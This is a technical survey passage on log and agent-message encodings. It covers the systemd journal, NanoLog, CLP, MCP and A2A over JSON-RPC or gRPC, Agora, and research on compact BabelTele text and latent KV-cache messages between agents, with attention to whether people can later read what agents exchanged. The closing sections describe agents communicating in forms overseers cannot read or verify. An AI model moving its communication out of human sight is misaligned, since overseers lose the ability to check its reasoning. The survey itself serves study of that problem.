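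The journal's current format remains compatible with that of its first versions, but old software may be unable to read a new file. The developers mark five of the format's features as incompatible, three of which are compression methods. Software that finds a mark it doesn't recognize should refuse the file and report that it needs an update. A reader of Slashdot's *Red Hat's Linux Changes Raise New Questions* objected that someone might have to start a broken machine from a rescue disc that lacked the software to read the journal. The same problem could arise with a disc that has the software, if the version is too old.

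Another worry was that a little damage could make much of the log unreadable. If part of a text file is damaged, a person can usually still read the lines before and after it. In the journal, damage to a list of entry positions could make intact entries unreachable. To limit the loss, systemd's rules say that a program that notices damage while writing must leave the file as it is and start a new one. A program that reads the file should skip the damaged part and show as much of the rest as possible. Uncompressed fields also remain in the file as text, so someone could search the raw bytes for "User harald logged in", but the time and process number would be elsewhere in the file.

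The loss of text tools was the easiest problem to solve, because the command journalctl prints entries as text that administrators can pass to grep. One LWN reader noted that administrators already had to unpack old syslog files, usually compressed with gzip, so for him the change only replaced one command with another. journalctl can also write JSON, or the format that systemd's *Journal Export Formats* describes for moving logs between machines. An export in this format is complete and simpler to parse than the original file, but it has no index.

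The journal can also forward messages to a syslog program, so distributions didn't have to choose between them immediately. The developers planned to run the journal alongside rsyslog in the Linux distribution Fedora 17. Debian 11 ran both by default, with the journal passing messages to rsyslog to write as text. By then the journal also saved its own copy, so most messages would end up on disk twice, according to the Debian Wiki. Since Debian 12, released in 2023, new installations haven't included rsyslog by default, so the binary journal is their only general system log unless the administrator installs a syslog program.

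People who upgrade from an older version can remove rsyslog too. But Debian warns that if they kept their own settings, the journal may keep its entries only until the next restart, which is often the first thing people try after a failure.

### NanoLog: leaving out the fixed text

The journal makes logs easier to search, while NanoLog makes them cheaper to write. Yang, Park and Ousterhout (2018), in *NanoLog*, designed it at Stanford for programs so fast that ordinary logging would slow them down. It relies on the fact that most of a log message is the same every time. One of its test messages is:

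```
buffer has consumed 1032024 bytes of extra storage, current allocation: 1016544 bytes
```

The message has 85 characters, but only the two numbers change, and each fits in four bytes. At compile time, NanoLog extracts the fixed text and assigns it an ID number. The running program then writes only that ID, the time and the two values. A separate decompressor rebuilds the message when someone wants to read it.

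*NanoLog*'s documentation compares how long a program has to spend on this message with different logging systems:

| Logging system | Median | 99.9% of messages take no longer than |
|---|---|---|
| NanoLog | 8 ns | 62 ns |
| Event Tracing for Windows | 177 ns | 3,183 ns |
| Log4j2 | 183 ns | 10,896 ns |
| spdlog | 437 ns | 1,416 ns |
| glog | 1,399 ns | 6,100 ns |

These are the developers' own measurements in small test programs. In applications, Yang and colleagues measured a typical delay of 18 nanoseconds. NanoLog could record up to 80 million simple messages per second. Analysis software that read the compact log directly ran more than eight times as fast because it had less data to load.

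NanoLog moves some of the work elsewhere. Yang and Ousterhout (2017), in *NanoLog*, an earlier presentation of the system, report that it uses one processor core, a megabyte of memory per thread and some disk bandwidth. Mistakes can also be more serious than in a text log. If a programmer passes a value of the wrong type and the compiler doesn't catch it, NanoLog may silently corrupt the log file.

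### CLP: searching logs without unpacking them

NanoLog works only for programs that use its library, whereas CLP (Compressed Log Processor) can compress text logs that already exist. Rodrigues, Luo and Yuan (2021) designed CLP to combine fast search with small files. Search tools such as Elasticsearch and Splunk are fast because they build an index, but the index can be about as large as the log. Compressors such as gzip save far more space, but a tool has to unpack the files before it can search them.

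This 114-character message, shown here on two lines, is a simplified version of their example:

```
2020-01-02T03:04:05.006 Task task_12 assigned to container at
node:172.128.0.41 (container_15), took 0.335 seconds
```

CLP separates the fixed text from the values. As Apache Pinot's *Stream ingestion with CLP* explains, it also distinguishes values that tend to recur, which it puts in a dictionary, from those that don't, which it encodes directly where it can. The message then becomes six numbers:

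| Part of the message | Stored as | How to recover the text |
|---|---|---|
| The date and time | 1577934245006 | count milliseconds from the start of 1970 |
| The fixed text, with gaps for the values | 4 | look up 4 in the template dictionary |
| task_12 | 8 | look up 8 in the variable dictionary |
| 172.128.0.41 | 9 | look up 9 in the variable dictionary |
| container_15 | 10 | look up 10 in the variable dictionary |
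| 0.335 | the number itself, in binary | convert it to decimal |

Even at eight bytes per number, this takes only 48 bytes. Four seconds later, task_14 goes to the same container and takes 0.115 seconds. The new message reuses dictionary entries 4, 9 and 10 and adds only task_14. Uber's *Reducing Logging Cost by Two Orders of Magnitude using CLP* compares CLP with the general-purpose compressor Zstandard. In a similar message, Zstandard finds four separate repeated strings where CLP finds one template.

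The dictionaries also speed up searches. If an engineer searches for container_15, CLP finds entry 10 and then looks for messages that contain it. If neither dictionary had a match, CLP would not have to look at the messages. Partial words are harder to search for because they can be ambiguous. An example is the search `Task * assigned to container*:172.128*`, where an asterisk stands for any text. Here "172.128" could begin a network address, which would be in the dictionary, or a decimal number, which would not, and "container" could belong to the fixed text or to a value. The researchers list six possible interpretations of this search. After finding the matches, CLP can restore their original text exactly.

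In the researchers' tests, CLP reduced logs to about 1/32 of their size on average:

| Tool | Original size divided by stored size |
|---|---|
| CLP | 32.20 |
| gzip | 16.38 |
| Splunk | 2.86 |
| Elasticsearch | 1.75 |

CLP searched 4.2 times as fast as Splunk, 1.3 times as fast as Elasticsearch and 7.8 times as fast as ripgrep, a tool that searches plain text. It also took in logs more than 13 times as fast as Splunk or Elasticsearch. The researchers work partly for YScope, which develops CLP, so they have an interest in these results.

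Uber's experience is better evidence that the method works in practice. *Modernizing Logging at Uber with CLP (Part II)* (Rodrigues, Xin and Luo, 2024) reports a compression ratio of 169 to 1 for logs from Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The ratio is probably so much higher than in the tests because these logs are more repetitive. Uber's programs compress each message as they write it, and a later stage packs the results more tightly. Writing so many logs had been wearing out the company's solid-state drives, and compression helped solve this. Uber put the cost of keeping a month of logs at $1.8 million a year without CLP and $10,000 with it.

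The saving also let Uber resume recording routine messages. The stored format is harder to read directly, but engineers can find out more about what their programs did. Yang and colleagues argued similarly that NanoLog lets developers log more often and in more detail. YScope now provides web pages for searching and viewing compressed logs, so engineers don't need to deal with the numbers themselves.

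### What has to survive with the log

To read a compressed log after a failure, engineers need the decoder and its dictionary as well as the data. They can easily lose the decoder with NanoLog's Preprocessor version, which generates a decompressor each time a program is compiled. The generated code differs even between two builds of the same program. If the program crashes and a programmer adds a log message to investigate, recompiling may overwrite the decompressor that fits the log from the crash. The programmer would then have to recreate the earlier build to read that log.

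NanoLog's other version, for C++17, largely avoids this. Its decompressor comes with the library and needs only the log file. The decompressor is built before the programmer writes any messages, so the log file must contain their fixed text. This makes the file slightly larger, but people can copy it to another machine and read it there with the standard decompressor.

CLP's dictionaries are just as essential. Without them, the example message would still show a time and a duration, but the rest would be the numbers 4, 8, 9 and 10. Losing them is like losing a Protobuf schema, except that the dictionaries contain much of the message as well as the labels. A backup therefore has to include them, and damage to a single template can remove the wording of thousands of messages. A plain text log repeats that wording in every line, which takes more space but means that damage to one line doesn't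 affect the others.

The journal keeps its fields in the same file as its entries, so an administrator who copies the file needs only a compatible reader. For logs that must last many years, the administrator can also export a JSON copy, which will be larger and slower to search but can be read without a journal reader. Investigators who want to know what AI agents told each other will likewise need someone to have kept both the messages and the means to decode them.

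## How agents call tools and each other: JSON-RPC and gRPC

Researchers were building agents that exchanged messages decades before language models, and they standardised text and binary encodings for those messages. Today's agents mostly use JSON, and Google has proposed a binary alternative for some of the reasons LinkedIn left JSON. But language models now read and write much of what agents send, and running a model costs far more than transmitting the messages.

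### KQML and FIPA ACL

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of an American research programme in the early 1990s. Each message names an act, such as asking or telling, and keeps it separate from the content. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, developed the idea further in its Agent Communication Language (ACL). In FIPA ACL, a shop's agent could tell a customer's agent the price of a lamp like this:

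```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name shop)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name ada))
  :content "price(lamp, 40)"
  :language Prolog
  :ontology furniture
  :in-reply-to q1)
```

The word "inform" marks a statement the sender believes is true. The language field gives the notation used for the content, and the ontology field names a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "price" and "lamp".

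FIPA specified three encodings for such a message. One is the text above, and another puts the same fields into XML. The third, called bit-efficient, replaces "inform" and each field name with a one-byte code. Two agents can also keep a table of strings already exchanged and send a short index instead of repeating them, much as HTTP/2 later did with headers. A program with the rules and the table can convert the message between encodings without changing its meaning.

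FIPA became part of the standards organisation IEEE in 2005, but its language never spread far beyond research. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, attributes this to the ontologies, which people had to write by hand for each subject and which were too rigid for open-ended tasks. Both languages were also hard to combine with web services, and a more compact encoding could not fix either problem.

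Agents built on language models don't need an ontology, because they can send each other ordinary sentences. But sentences can be ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to book a flight to Springfield. The protocol delivers the words intact, but Illinois and Massachusetts both have a Springfield, so an observer can read the whole message and still not know which city the sender meant. They surveyed 18 protocols and found that most offer little support for resolving such ambiguity, so developers have to handle it in prompts or in their own code.

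### What MCP and A2A officially support

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools such as search engines, databases and calendars. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client in the agent's software calls them. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

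Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other, including those from different companies. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents send it tasks and receive messages or files in return.

The two protocols have different policies on encodings:

| Protocol | Official encodings | How the messages travel |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 specification | JSON-RPC only | HTTP, or the input and output of a program on the same machine |
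| A2A, version 1.0 | JSON-RPC, plain JSON, or Protocol Buffers through gRPC | HTTP |

JSON-RPC is a convention for calling a function in another program by sending JSON. A2A defines its messages in a Protocol Buffers schema and derives the JSON versions from it. An A2A agent has to support only one of JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON, so a client that knows only gRPC can't communicate with an agent that offers only JSON-RPC unless something translates between them.

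In an early design document, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project said it limited the number of official transports (methods of delivering messages) because each addition creates new combinations of client and server that may not work together. MCP's *Overview* (2026), part of the July specification, lets developers build their own transports but requires them to preserve the JSON-RPC message format.

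### One tool call, step by step

Before the agent can use a tool, its client asks the server for a list. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The client adds these to the text that the model reads. If the model decides to search for otters, it generates a short piece of text that names the tool and its argument, and the client turns this into a request. This one follows an example from the July announcement, without its metadata:

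```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search","arguments":{"q":"otters"}}}
```

The method says that this is a tool call, and the parameters name the tool and supply the search term. The server runs the search and could return this, again without metadata:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"result":{"content":[
 {"type":"text","text":"Sea otters often float on their backs."}]}}
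```

The client uses the number 1 to match the reply to the request. It then takes the sentence about sea otters out of the reply and adds it to the model's text. The model continues from there and never handles the network message.

If the server runs on the same machine, each message is a single line that ends with a line break. A line break inside a string can't be mistaken for the end of the message, because JSON writes it as the two characters \n. A programmer can save the lines to a file and read them. Over the internet, the same JSON is usually encrypted, so the programmer has to record it at either end or at a gateway that can decrypt it.

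The July release made individual messages easier to interpret. Earlier versions began with a handshake and kept a session open, so the meaning of a request could depend on what came before. Now every request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it can return an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. The change adds bytes to each message and can add tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. Its purpose was to let any copy of a server answer any request, but it also helps a person who starts reading a recording halfway through.

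Requests over HTTP must also repeat the method and the tool's name in the headers, so that gateways can route or block calls without parsing the JSON. If a header and the body don't match, the server must reject the request. Otherwise a gateway could approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server ran a different one named in the body. HTTP request smuggling exploits a similar mismatch over the length of a message.

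Local messages may become harder to read. In a roadmap updated in November 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project plans to use HTTP for local servers too, and believes HTTP/2 would work. The JSON would stay the same, but HTTP/2 would wrap it in binary frames, so programmers would need a decoder to extract it. These plans are tentative.

### Google's case for gRPC

Moreno and Roth (2026) set out Google Cloud's proposal in a January post, *A gRPC transport for the Model Context Protocol*. They propose a custom transport that developers could add to MCP's libraries, although the post's web address uses the word "native" for gRPC transport.

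To offer its services to agents through MCP, a company whose services already use gRPC has to run a gateway that translates between JSON-RPC and gRPC. Moreno and Roth's main practical argument for a gRPC transport is that it would make this gateway unnecessary. They quote an engineer at Spotify, where gRPC is the standard for internal services. The company had built experimental support for MCP over gRPC and found that it reduced the work of writing MCP servers.

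They also argue that Protocol Buffers can reject values of the wrong type as soon as a message arrives, and that gRPC lets both sides send continuous streams of data. gRPC also has built-in limits that stop a fast tool from overwhelming an agent, and administrators can allow or forbid individual functions. They say binary encoding makes messages up to ten times smaller.

*A gRPC Transport for Model Context Protocol*, a 2026 conference talk by Bhardwaj, a Google engineer, describes Google's version. Its schema would have a separate function for each MCP operation, such as CallTool, and typed messages for each, rather than simply wrapping the JSON in a binary message. Google has published the schema, so anyone who records an unencrypted call could decode it.

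Google's first schema made limited use of streaming, one of the arguments for gRPC. In January, a developer who had written his own gRPC version pointed out that only CallTool returned a stream. Every other method took one request and returned one reply, so a client would have to poll for changes to a list of resources.

### Why MCP still requires JSON-RPC

In November 2025, the developer asheshvidyut (2025) proposed a change to MCP's Python library to allow other transports. A maintainer closed the proposal in January because he saw no need for a new interface. Later that day he recognised that the library builds and checks JSON-RPC messages in the part that every transport shares, and that the specification also defines its data types in terms of JSON-RPC. He concluded that a gRPC transport could not comply with MCP until the specification separated its data types from JSON-RPC.

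Roth replied that MCP's core maintainers had agreed in December to support pluggable transports. A participant who led that effort added that the agreement did not endorse gRPC for the specification. In March, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* (2026) ruled out new official transports for that cycle, and the July specification still required JSON-RPC. Google's schema replaces the JSON-RPC messages, so it doesn't meet the current rule for custom transports.

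Bhardwaj said in the talk that a formal proposal for pluggable transports was under review and that Google's Python version was still in development. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, listed gRPC as an option for later work, provided it doesn't fragment the standard. The November roadmap doesn't mention gRPC, and its plan for a single HTTP-based transport suggests a different direction.

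The proponents acknowledge some drawbacks. In the talk *Scaling AI*, Bhardwaj says that people can't read the format, that it adds a software dependency and that its traffic is more complex to inspect. He also mentions the conflict between strict and dynamic schemas, which may be the hardest of these to resolve. An MCP client may discover a tool only at runtime, so it can't have compiled code for the tool's arguments in advance, as an ordinary gRPC program does. Either each message has to include the argument names or the client needs a way to fetch and use new schemas while it is running.

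Google's difficulties with MCP also weaken the case for changing the encoding. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* (2026) describes the "hard wall" its engineers hit when they deployed MCP across the company's cloud, because sessions tied each client to one server. Van Gent and Smith's *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (2025) had also identified these lasting connections as the bottleneck for large deployments. The July release removed sessions but left the JSON unchanged.

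### How much smaller the messages would be

Neither Moreno and Roth nor Bhardwaj describes a test behind the tenfold figure, and nobody appears to have published an independent measurement for MCP messages. Atlassian's cached data shrank about fivefold when the company switched to Protocol Buffers, but that data had a fixed schema.

The otter request takes 100 bytes on one line. Protocol Buffers has a generic structure for fields that the schema doesn't list. If the search argument used that structure, the message would take 25 bytes, plus a five-byte gRPC prefix. The method's name would move to an HTTP header, so the total saving would be somewhat less than 70 bytes.

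Replies are often longer, and a binary format shrinks them less. If the search returned 2,000 characters of plain English, the JSON around them in the example would take 73 bytes. Even removing all 73 would make the reply only 3.5% smaller, because the English would stay the same size.

A tenfold reduction is more plausible for long lists of numbers with long field names. *Beyond JSON-RPC*, a talk about using gRPC with the machine-learning library PyTorch, criticizes JSON for the processor time needed to parse it and the bandwidth it needs for large numerical data. The argument is stronger for such data, especially if one program passes the numbers to another and no language model has to read them.

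### The model reads the same tokens

Suppose that the tenfold claim is correct and a tool's result shrinks from 20,000 bytes to 2,000. The model can't use the binary message directly, so the client first turns it back into text. The following example assumes that four characters make one token, that the network carries 100 megabits per second, and that the model reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 60. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements:

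| Step | JSON | Protocol Buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Send the result | 1.6 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Parse it | 0.1 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Model reads 5,000 tokens | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Model writes a 300-token answer | 5,000 ms | 5,000 ms |
| Total | 5,501.7 ms | 5,500.2 ms |

The binary format saves 1.5 milliseconds out of 5.5 seconds, or about 0.03%. It also saves very little money. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the model's reading costs 1.5 cents, while the 18,000 bytes saved are worth less than 0.0002 cents if the network costs 9 cents per gigabyte. The network carries the result only once, but an agent usually reads it again at each later step of its task, often at a discount.

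A company that handles millions of calls might still save a useful amount of server processor time by using a binary encoding, as LinkedIn did. Tools that respond to ordinary programs in a few milliseconds would also gain proportionally more. But when an agent has to wait for a model after every call, the encoding adds little to the total time.

Changing the text that the model reads has a much larger effect. A weather tool might return each reading as `{"hour":13,"temp":21.5}`, which takes 23 characters. A table that lists the column names once, in a header, needs only `13,21.5` for each. For 200 readings, this cuts the text by about two-thirds and should save a good share of the tokens. The saving is the same whether the text arrives through JSON-RPC or gRPC, and a person can still read the table.

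MCP's designers are working on this problem too. Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (August 2026) points out that connecting to a server with a hundred tools loads all their descriptions into the model's context before the user has asked anything. Models also tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. The designers therefore want servers to offer a few tools at first and reveal more as the conversation narrows.

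Files need a different solution, because a model often has to move a file without reading it. In a draft that the Model Context Protocol project published in November, the client sends a large file directly to storage and gives the server only its type, size and identifier, and optionally its name. This saves far more tokens than a binary encoding of the whole exchange could, but even a complete log of the MCP messages doesn't contain the file. The message can also include a hash of the contents, so if someone has kept a copy of the file, an investigator can check that it's the right one.

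### Agora: using a model only when needed

Agents save the most when they can handle a message without running a model. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Samuele Marro, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, an early design based on this idea. Agents can discuss anything in natural language, but a model has to process every message. Fixed formats take little compute to process, but programmers have to agree on each one and write code for it. In Agora, agents use natural language for rare requests and create fixed formats for frequent ones.

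Suppose one agent often asks another for the weather. At first it asks in ordinary sentences, and the other agent's model works out the answer. After several similar requests, the agents negotiate a format and describe it in a protocol document. It might specify that a request contains a place and a date, and that the reply contains a temperature. Each agent's model can then write a routine, a short program that produces or handles such messages. From then on the routines exchange the data without a model. If a request doesn't fit the format or a routine fails, the agents can return to natural language.

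In a test with two agents, negotiating a format and writing the routines cost about 4.3 cents in model fees, while one exchange in natural language cost about 2 cents. The agreement therefore saved money by the third exchange. In a network of 100 agents simulated by Marro and colleagues, communication cost about $36 with natural language alone and about $8 with Agora.

Agora's own designers ran these demonstrations, and the saving depends on how often requests repeat. Agents that rarely ask the same kind of question would spend computation negotiating routines they hardly use. The saving comes from replacing calls to a model with ordinary code, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation. It doesn't require a binary format, because Agora's routines can exchange JSON.

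Agora has influenced research more than practice so far. MCP and A2A, which companies have adopted much more widely, specify their message formats in advance, so agents don't have to invent new ones. An MCP tool still does part of what an Agora routine does, because it runs ordinary code to perform a frequent task when the model calls it. But a programmer usually writes the tool's code and argument schema before any agent uses them.

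An Agora message identifies its protocol document by a hash of the document's text. A reader who has the document can check that it is the right one and use it to interpret the fields. The hash can't be turned back into the document, so if every copy is lost, the message is as hard to interpret as an old Protobuf message without its schema. Agents could create thousands of these formats without a person choosing any of them, so archiving the documents automatically is more important than it was for formats that programmers wrote. People could then look up what each field was supposed to mean, because the agents had to describe it in words before using it.

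## Agent messages that people cannot read

Agora saves money by keeping models out of frequent exchanges. When models have to write and read the messages themselves, the savings have to come from the content of the messages, because running the models costs far more than sending data over the network. Agents can use fewer tokens, or they can send their internal numbers instead of words. Researchers have tried both, and people struggle to read the resulting messages.

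Sending a message in words takes computation at both ends. The sender needs a complete pass through the model for each token, and the receiver then processes the text into its own internal numbers. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods that avoid some of this work, estimates that the two ends do about the same amount of computation. Writing takes longer, though, because a model can read all the tokens of a message in parallel but has to choose each new one before starting on the next.

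Putting a message into words also loses information. Before a model writes "Springfield", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The receiver sees only the chosen word and can't tell how probable the alternatives were.

### BabelTele: compact text written for models

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted existing models to write for an equally intelligent language model rather than a person. They asked the models to ignore the grammar of any single language, pick the densest words from all languages, use emoji and mathematical symbols where these helped, and keep every detail. The researchers call the result BabelTele. They didn't train the models to write or read it, and they provided no codebook.

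Their longest example condenses a Chinese court judgment about a property sale. These are some of its parts:

| Fragment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the buyer, who had sued |
| Δ1 | the property developer |
| Δ234 | three people who had paid to use the developer's business qualification |
| Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab | the developer lent its qualification, so the parties are jointly liable |
| 驳回上诉,维持原判 | appeal dismissed, original judgment upheld |

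Someone who knows Chinese and legal shorthand, in which π and Δ stand for plaintiff and defendant, could work out much of this. But the example apparently gets the buyer's name wrong. The English source has Wan Xiaxia, while the compact version has 万小霞, which is Wan Xiaoxia. An English spelling doesn't show which Chinese characters a name contains, so the characters seem to be a guess.

The researchers tested readability with 10 long passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. University students answered less accurately from the BabelTele versions than from the originals and found them harder, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. Gemini had written the BabelTele versions, so this test doesn't show whether other models could read them.

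A larger test does, with 214 questions about long passages. The models wrote their compact versions before anyone showed them the questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the pairs:

| Text | Read by GPT-5.4 | Read by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| BabelTele by GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| BabelTele by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
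| BabelTele by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| BabelTele by Kimi | 70.6 | 76.6 | 77.1 |

Which model wrote the text mattered more than which model read it. Kimi scored only 68.7% on its own text, below all three readers in the table, so it had probably left out or garbled details rather than invented a private code. Zhu and colleagues highlight a result in which BabelTele was 27.9% as long as the original and preserved 99.5% of its meaning, which they measure mainly by accuracy on questions. Across the pairs in this test, models kept between about 74% and 99.5% of their original accuracy. Even a high-scoring text may contain errors, since a wrong name lowers the score only if a question covers it.

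Shorter messages can also take a model more reasoning to read. DeepSeek used an average of 473 tokens of reasoning to answer a question from the original passage, and 1,613 to answer from Gemini's compact version. At the speeds assumed earlier for a tool call, writing the extra 1,140 tokens would take 19 seconds, while leaving 8,000 tokens out of the input would save less than one second. The effect varied a great deal. DeepSeek needed only 628 tokens with Claude's version, and in another test some models reasoned less than they had with the original.

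Zhu and colleagues also tried BabelTele between two agents working together on research tasks. It cut the tokens in their messages by 39% when both agents ran on Gemini and by 44% when one ran on GPT-5.4, with scores at 96.6% and 99.7% of their previous level. A model compressed each message before passing it on. Compression also uses tokens, so the method is most useful for messages that agents read repeatedly.

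Giving up readability doesn't always make the text shorter. In a test that compressed records of past conversations for an agent's memory, BabelTele used 1,382 tokens per question, compared with 1,366 for an ordinary summary. Accuracy was 62.5% with BabelTele, 61.1% with the summary and 64.8% with the full text. A developer who chose BabelTele over the summary would have given up a readable record for a 1.4-point gain in accuracy.

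BabelTele is hard to place on the scale from readable to opaque. A text viewer shows every character, and a person can understand parts of it. But no published rules define its arrows and emojis, and a model may use the same symbol differently in the next message. BabelTele is therefore not decodable and, in the strict sense, opaque. It is only mildly opaque, because anyone can ask a model for a translation, which will usually be mostly right. A person still needs the original text to check whether the buyer's name is correct.

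### How a model can send its internal state

Latent messages contain no words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers based on the earlier tokens, and its output is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and chooses a token, which becomes its next input.

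The model also keeps two lists for each token at each layer. It uses the first, the key, to determine how relevant the token is to each later token, and the second, the value, to pass information to those later tokens. The model stores these lists in the key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

An agent can send any of these numbers. CIPHER, one of the methods in Liu's survey, sends an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the sender's probabilities. Interlat, the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), sends a series of hidden states. A small trained adapter adjusts them, and the receiver takes them as part of its input, between tokens that mark their start and end.

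Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, send KV caches. In one version of their system, LatentMAS, four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It then computes a hidden state but doesn't choose a word. It multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, so that the result resembles an ordinary embedding, and uses it as the next input. It can repeat this up to 80 times, and each step adds to the cache.
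3. The software copies the planner's cache and puts it in front of the critic's cache at every layer. The critic can then use those entries as if it had processed them itself.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same, and only the solver writes an answer in words.

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the receiver gets everything in the sender's cache. But this doesn't help a person who wants to know what the planner proposed. An observer can load the cache into the same model and ask for a summary, but has no exact translation to check the summary against. Only the part of the cache that comes from the question and instructions has a known text. People can't read the steps after that because they were never written as text.

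### Capacity and information

Liu compares how much information a token and a hidden state can hold. A token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, because it is chosen from a limited vocabulary. A hidden state often has 4,096 numbers or more, and 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each take up 131,072 bits. Liu uses a more cautious figure of 40,000 bits. Either way, a hidden state can hold three to four orders of magnitude more than a token.

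This is a calculation of capacity, and no experiment has measured a gain of that size. A message can carry much less information than its capacity allows. The binary memcached request, for example, consisted mostly of zeros. The comparison is also between one hidden state and one token, though a message usually has many tokens, as Liu acknowledges. By the same count, about 2,700 tokens could carry 40,000 bits.

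A latent message can also give the receiver only a limited amount of new information. The planner in LatentMAS computes its cache from its prompt without any random choices, and the critic runs the same model, so the critic could compute the entire cache itself if it had the prompt. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the cache therefore contains at most about 1,700 bits that the critic doesn't already have. A latent message can still be useful, since it saves the critic that computation and may include details that a short written message would leave out.

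Zou and colleagues make a similar theoretical claim, that latent steps in the model Qwen3-8B can be 377 times as efficient as text. The gains they measured were large, but much smaller than that. Compared with agents that exchanged text, LatentMAS used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming.

### Whether the message caused the gain

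The accuracy figures are less clear than the savings. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy, but that is the largest gain over a single agent or a group that used text. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 95.6% | 656 |
| Several agents using text | 99.1% | 2,085 |
| Several agents using LatentMAS | 98.8% | 490 |

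Here the latent agents were slightly less accurate than those using text, but they needed less than a quarter of the tokens.

Across all nine tests, LatentMAS gained an average of 2.8% over text when the agents worked in sequence. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether such gains come from the content of the messages. They gave the receiver a cache the sender had produced for a different question. If the receiver relied on the sender's reasoning about the question it was answering, the swap should have lowered its score.

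On standard tests, giving the receiver the cache for another question made hardly any difference. On a set of medical questions, this swap lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered it by 14.7 points. The receiver seems to have needed a normal-looking cache, but not one that concerned its own question, probably because it could read the question itself and answer it without help.

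Cheng and colleagues then designed a task that the receiver couldn't do alone. The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it got about a quarter right, as it would by guessing. With the cache for another question, it usually gave the answer that fitted that question's facts.

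So latent messages can transmit precise information, and the receiver uses it when it has no other source. But a higher score on a standard test doesn't show that this happened, and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from separate tests. The receiver answered every question correctly when it got the facts as ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues included this text version to check that the task was possible, and they don't treat it as a fair comparison between text and latent messages.

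Two other systems did worse on the invented facts. One, which sends only some layers of the cache, transmitted part of the information. The other, which uses a trained converter to pass caches between different models, showed no detectable transfer.

### Large messages that only some models can use

Latent messages use fewer tokens than text but far more bytes. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses a small 28-layer model whose cache holds 14,336 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 29 kilobytes in the cache, compared with about four bytes as text. The cache for a 1,000-token conversation is about 29 megabytes. On the 100-megabit network assumed earlier, it would take 2.3 seconds to send, while the text would take a third of a millisecond.

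Message size on the network, which hardly mattered for JSON, therefore matters again. By Liu's formula, a transfer is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes to set up, send, adapt to the receiver and insert. Not having to write 300 tokens saves the sender five seconds at the assumed speed, so a 2.3-second transfer is worthwhile. For a 5,000-token conversation, the transfer would take more than 11 seconds, which is longer than the time it would save. Latent messages make most sense between processors in the same machine, where the transfer is much faster.

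Researchers are trying to make the messages smaller. The method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from a single layer, which would reduce 29 megabytes to about one. The method in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead sends only selected new entries, and the paper reports that this largely preserves performance.

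Compatibility is a harder problem. Deng and colleagues gave one model a full passage and another the same passage with the answer blanked out, then shared the first model's internal state with the second. When both were copies of the same model and the researchers had trained a small adapter, the second could do about as well as if it had read the full passage. When the models came from different families, the second did no better than with the blanked passage alone, whichever method they tried. A few other researchers have connected different models, usually by training a converter, but an agent can't simply send a cache to an unfamiliar agent as it can send a sentence. BabelTele has a clear advantage here.

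### The argument against human language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that words are the wrong medium for agents, even if tokens cost nothing. In their account, many different internal states of a model produce the same words, so the receiving agent can't recover the sender's state from a message. It reconstructs a slightly different state and bases its next message on that. Over many rounds the differences add up, and the agents may end up pursuing different goals.

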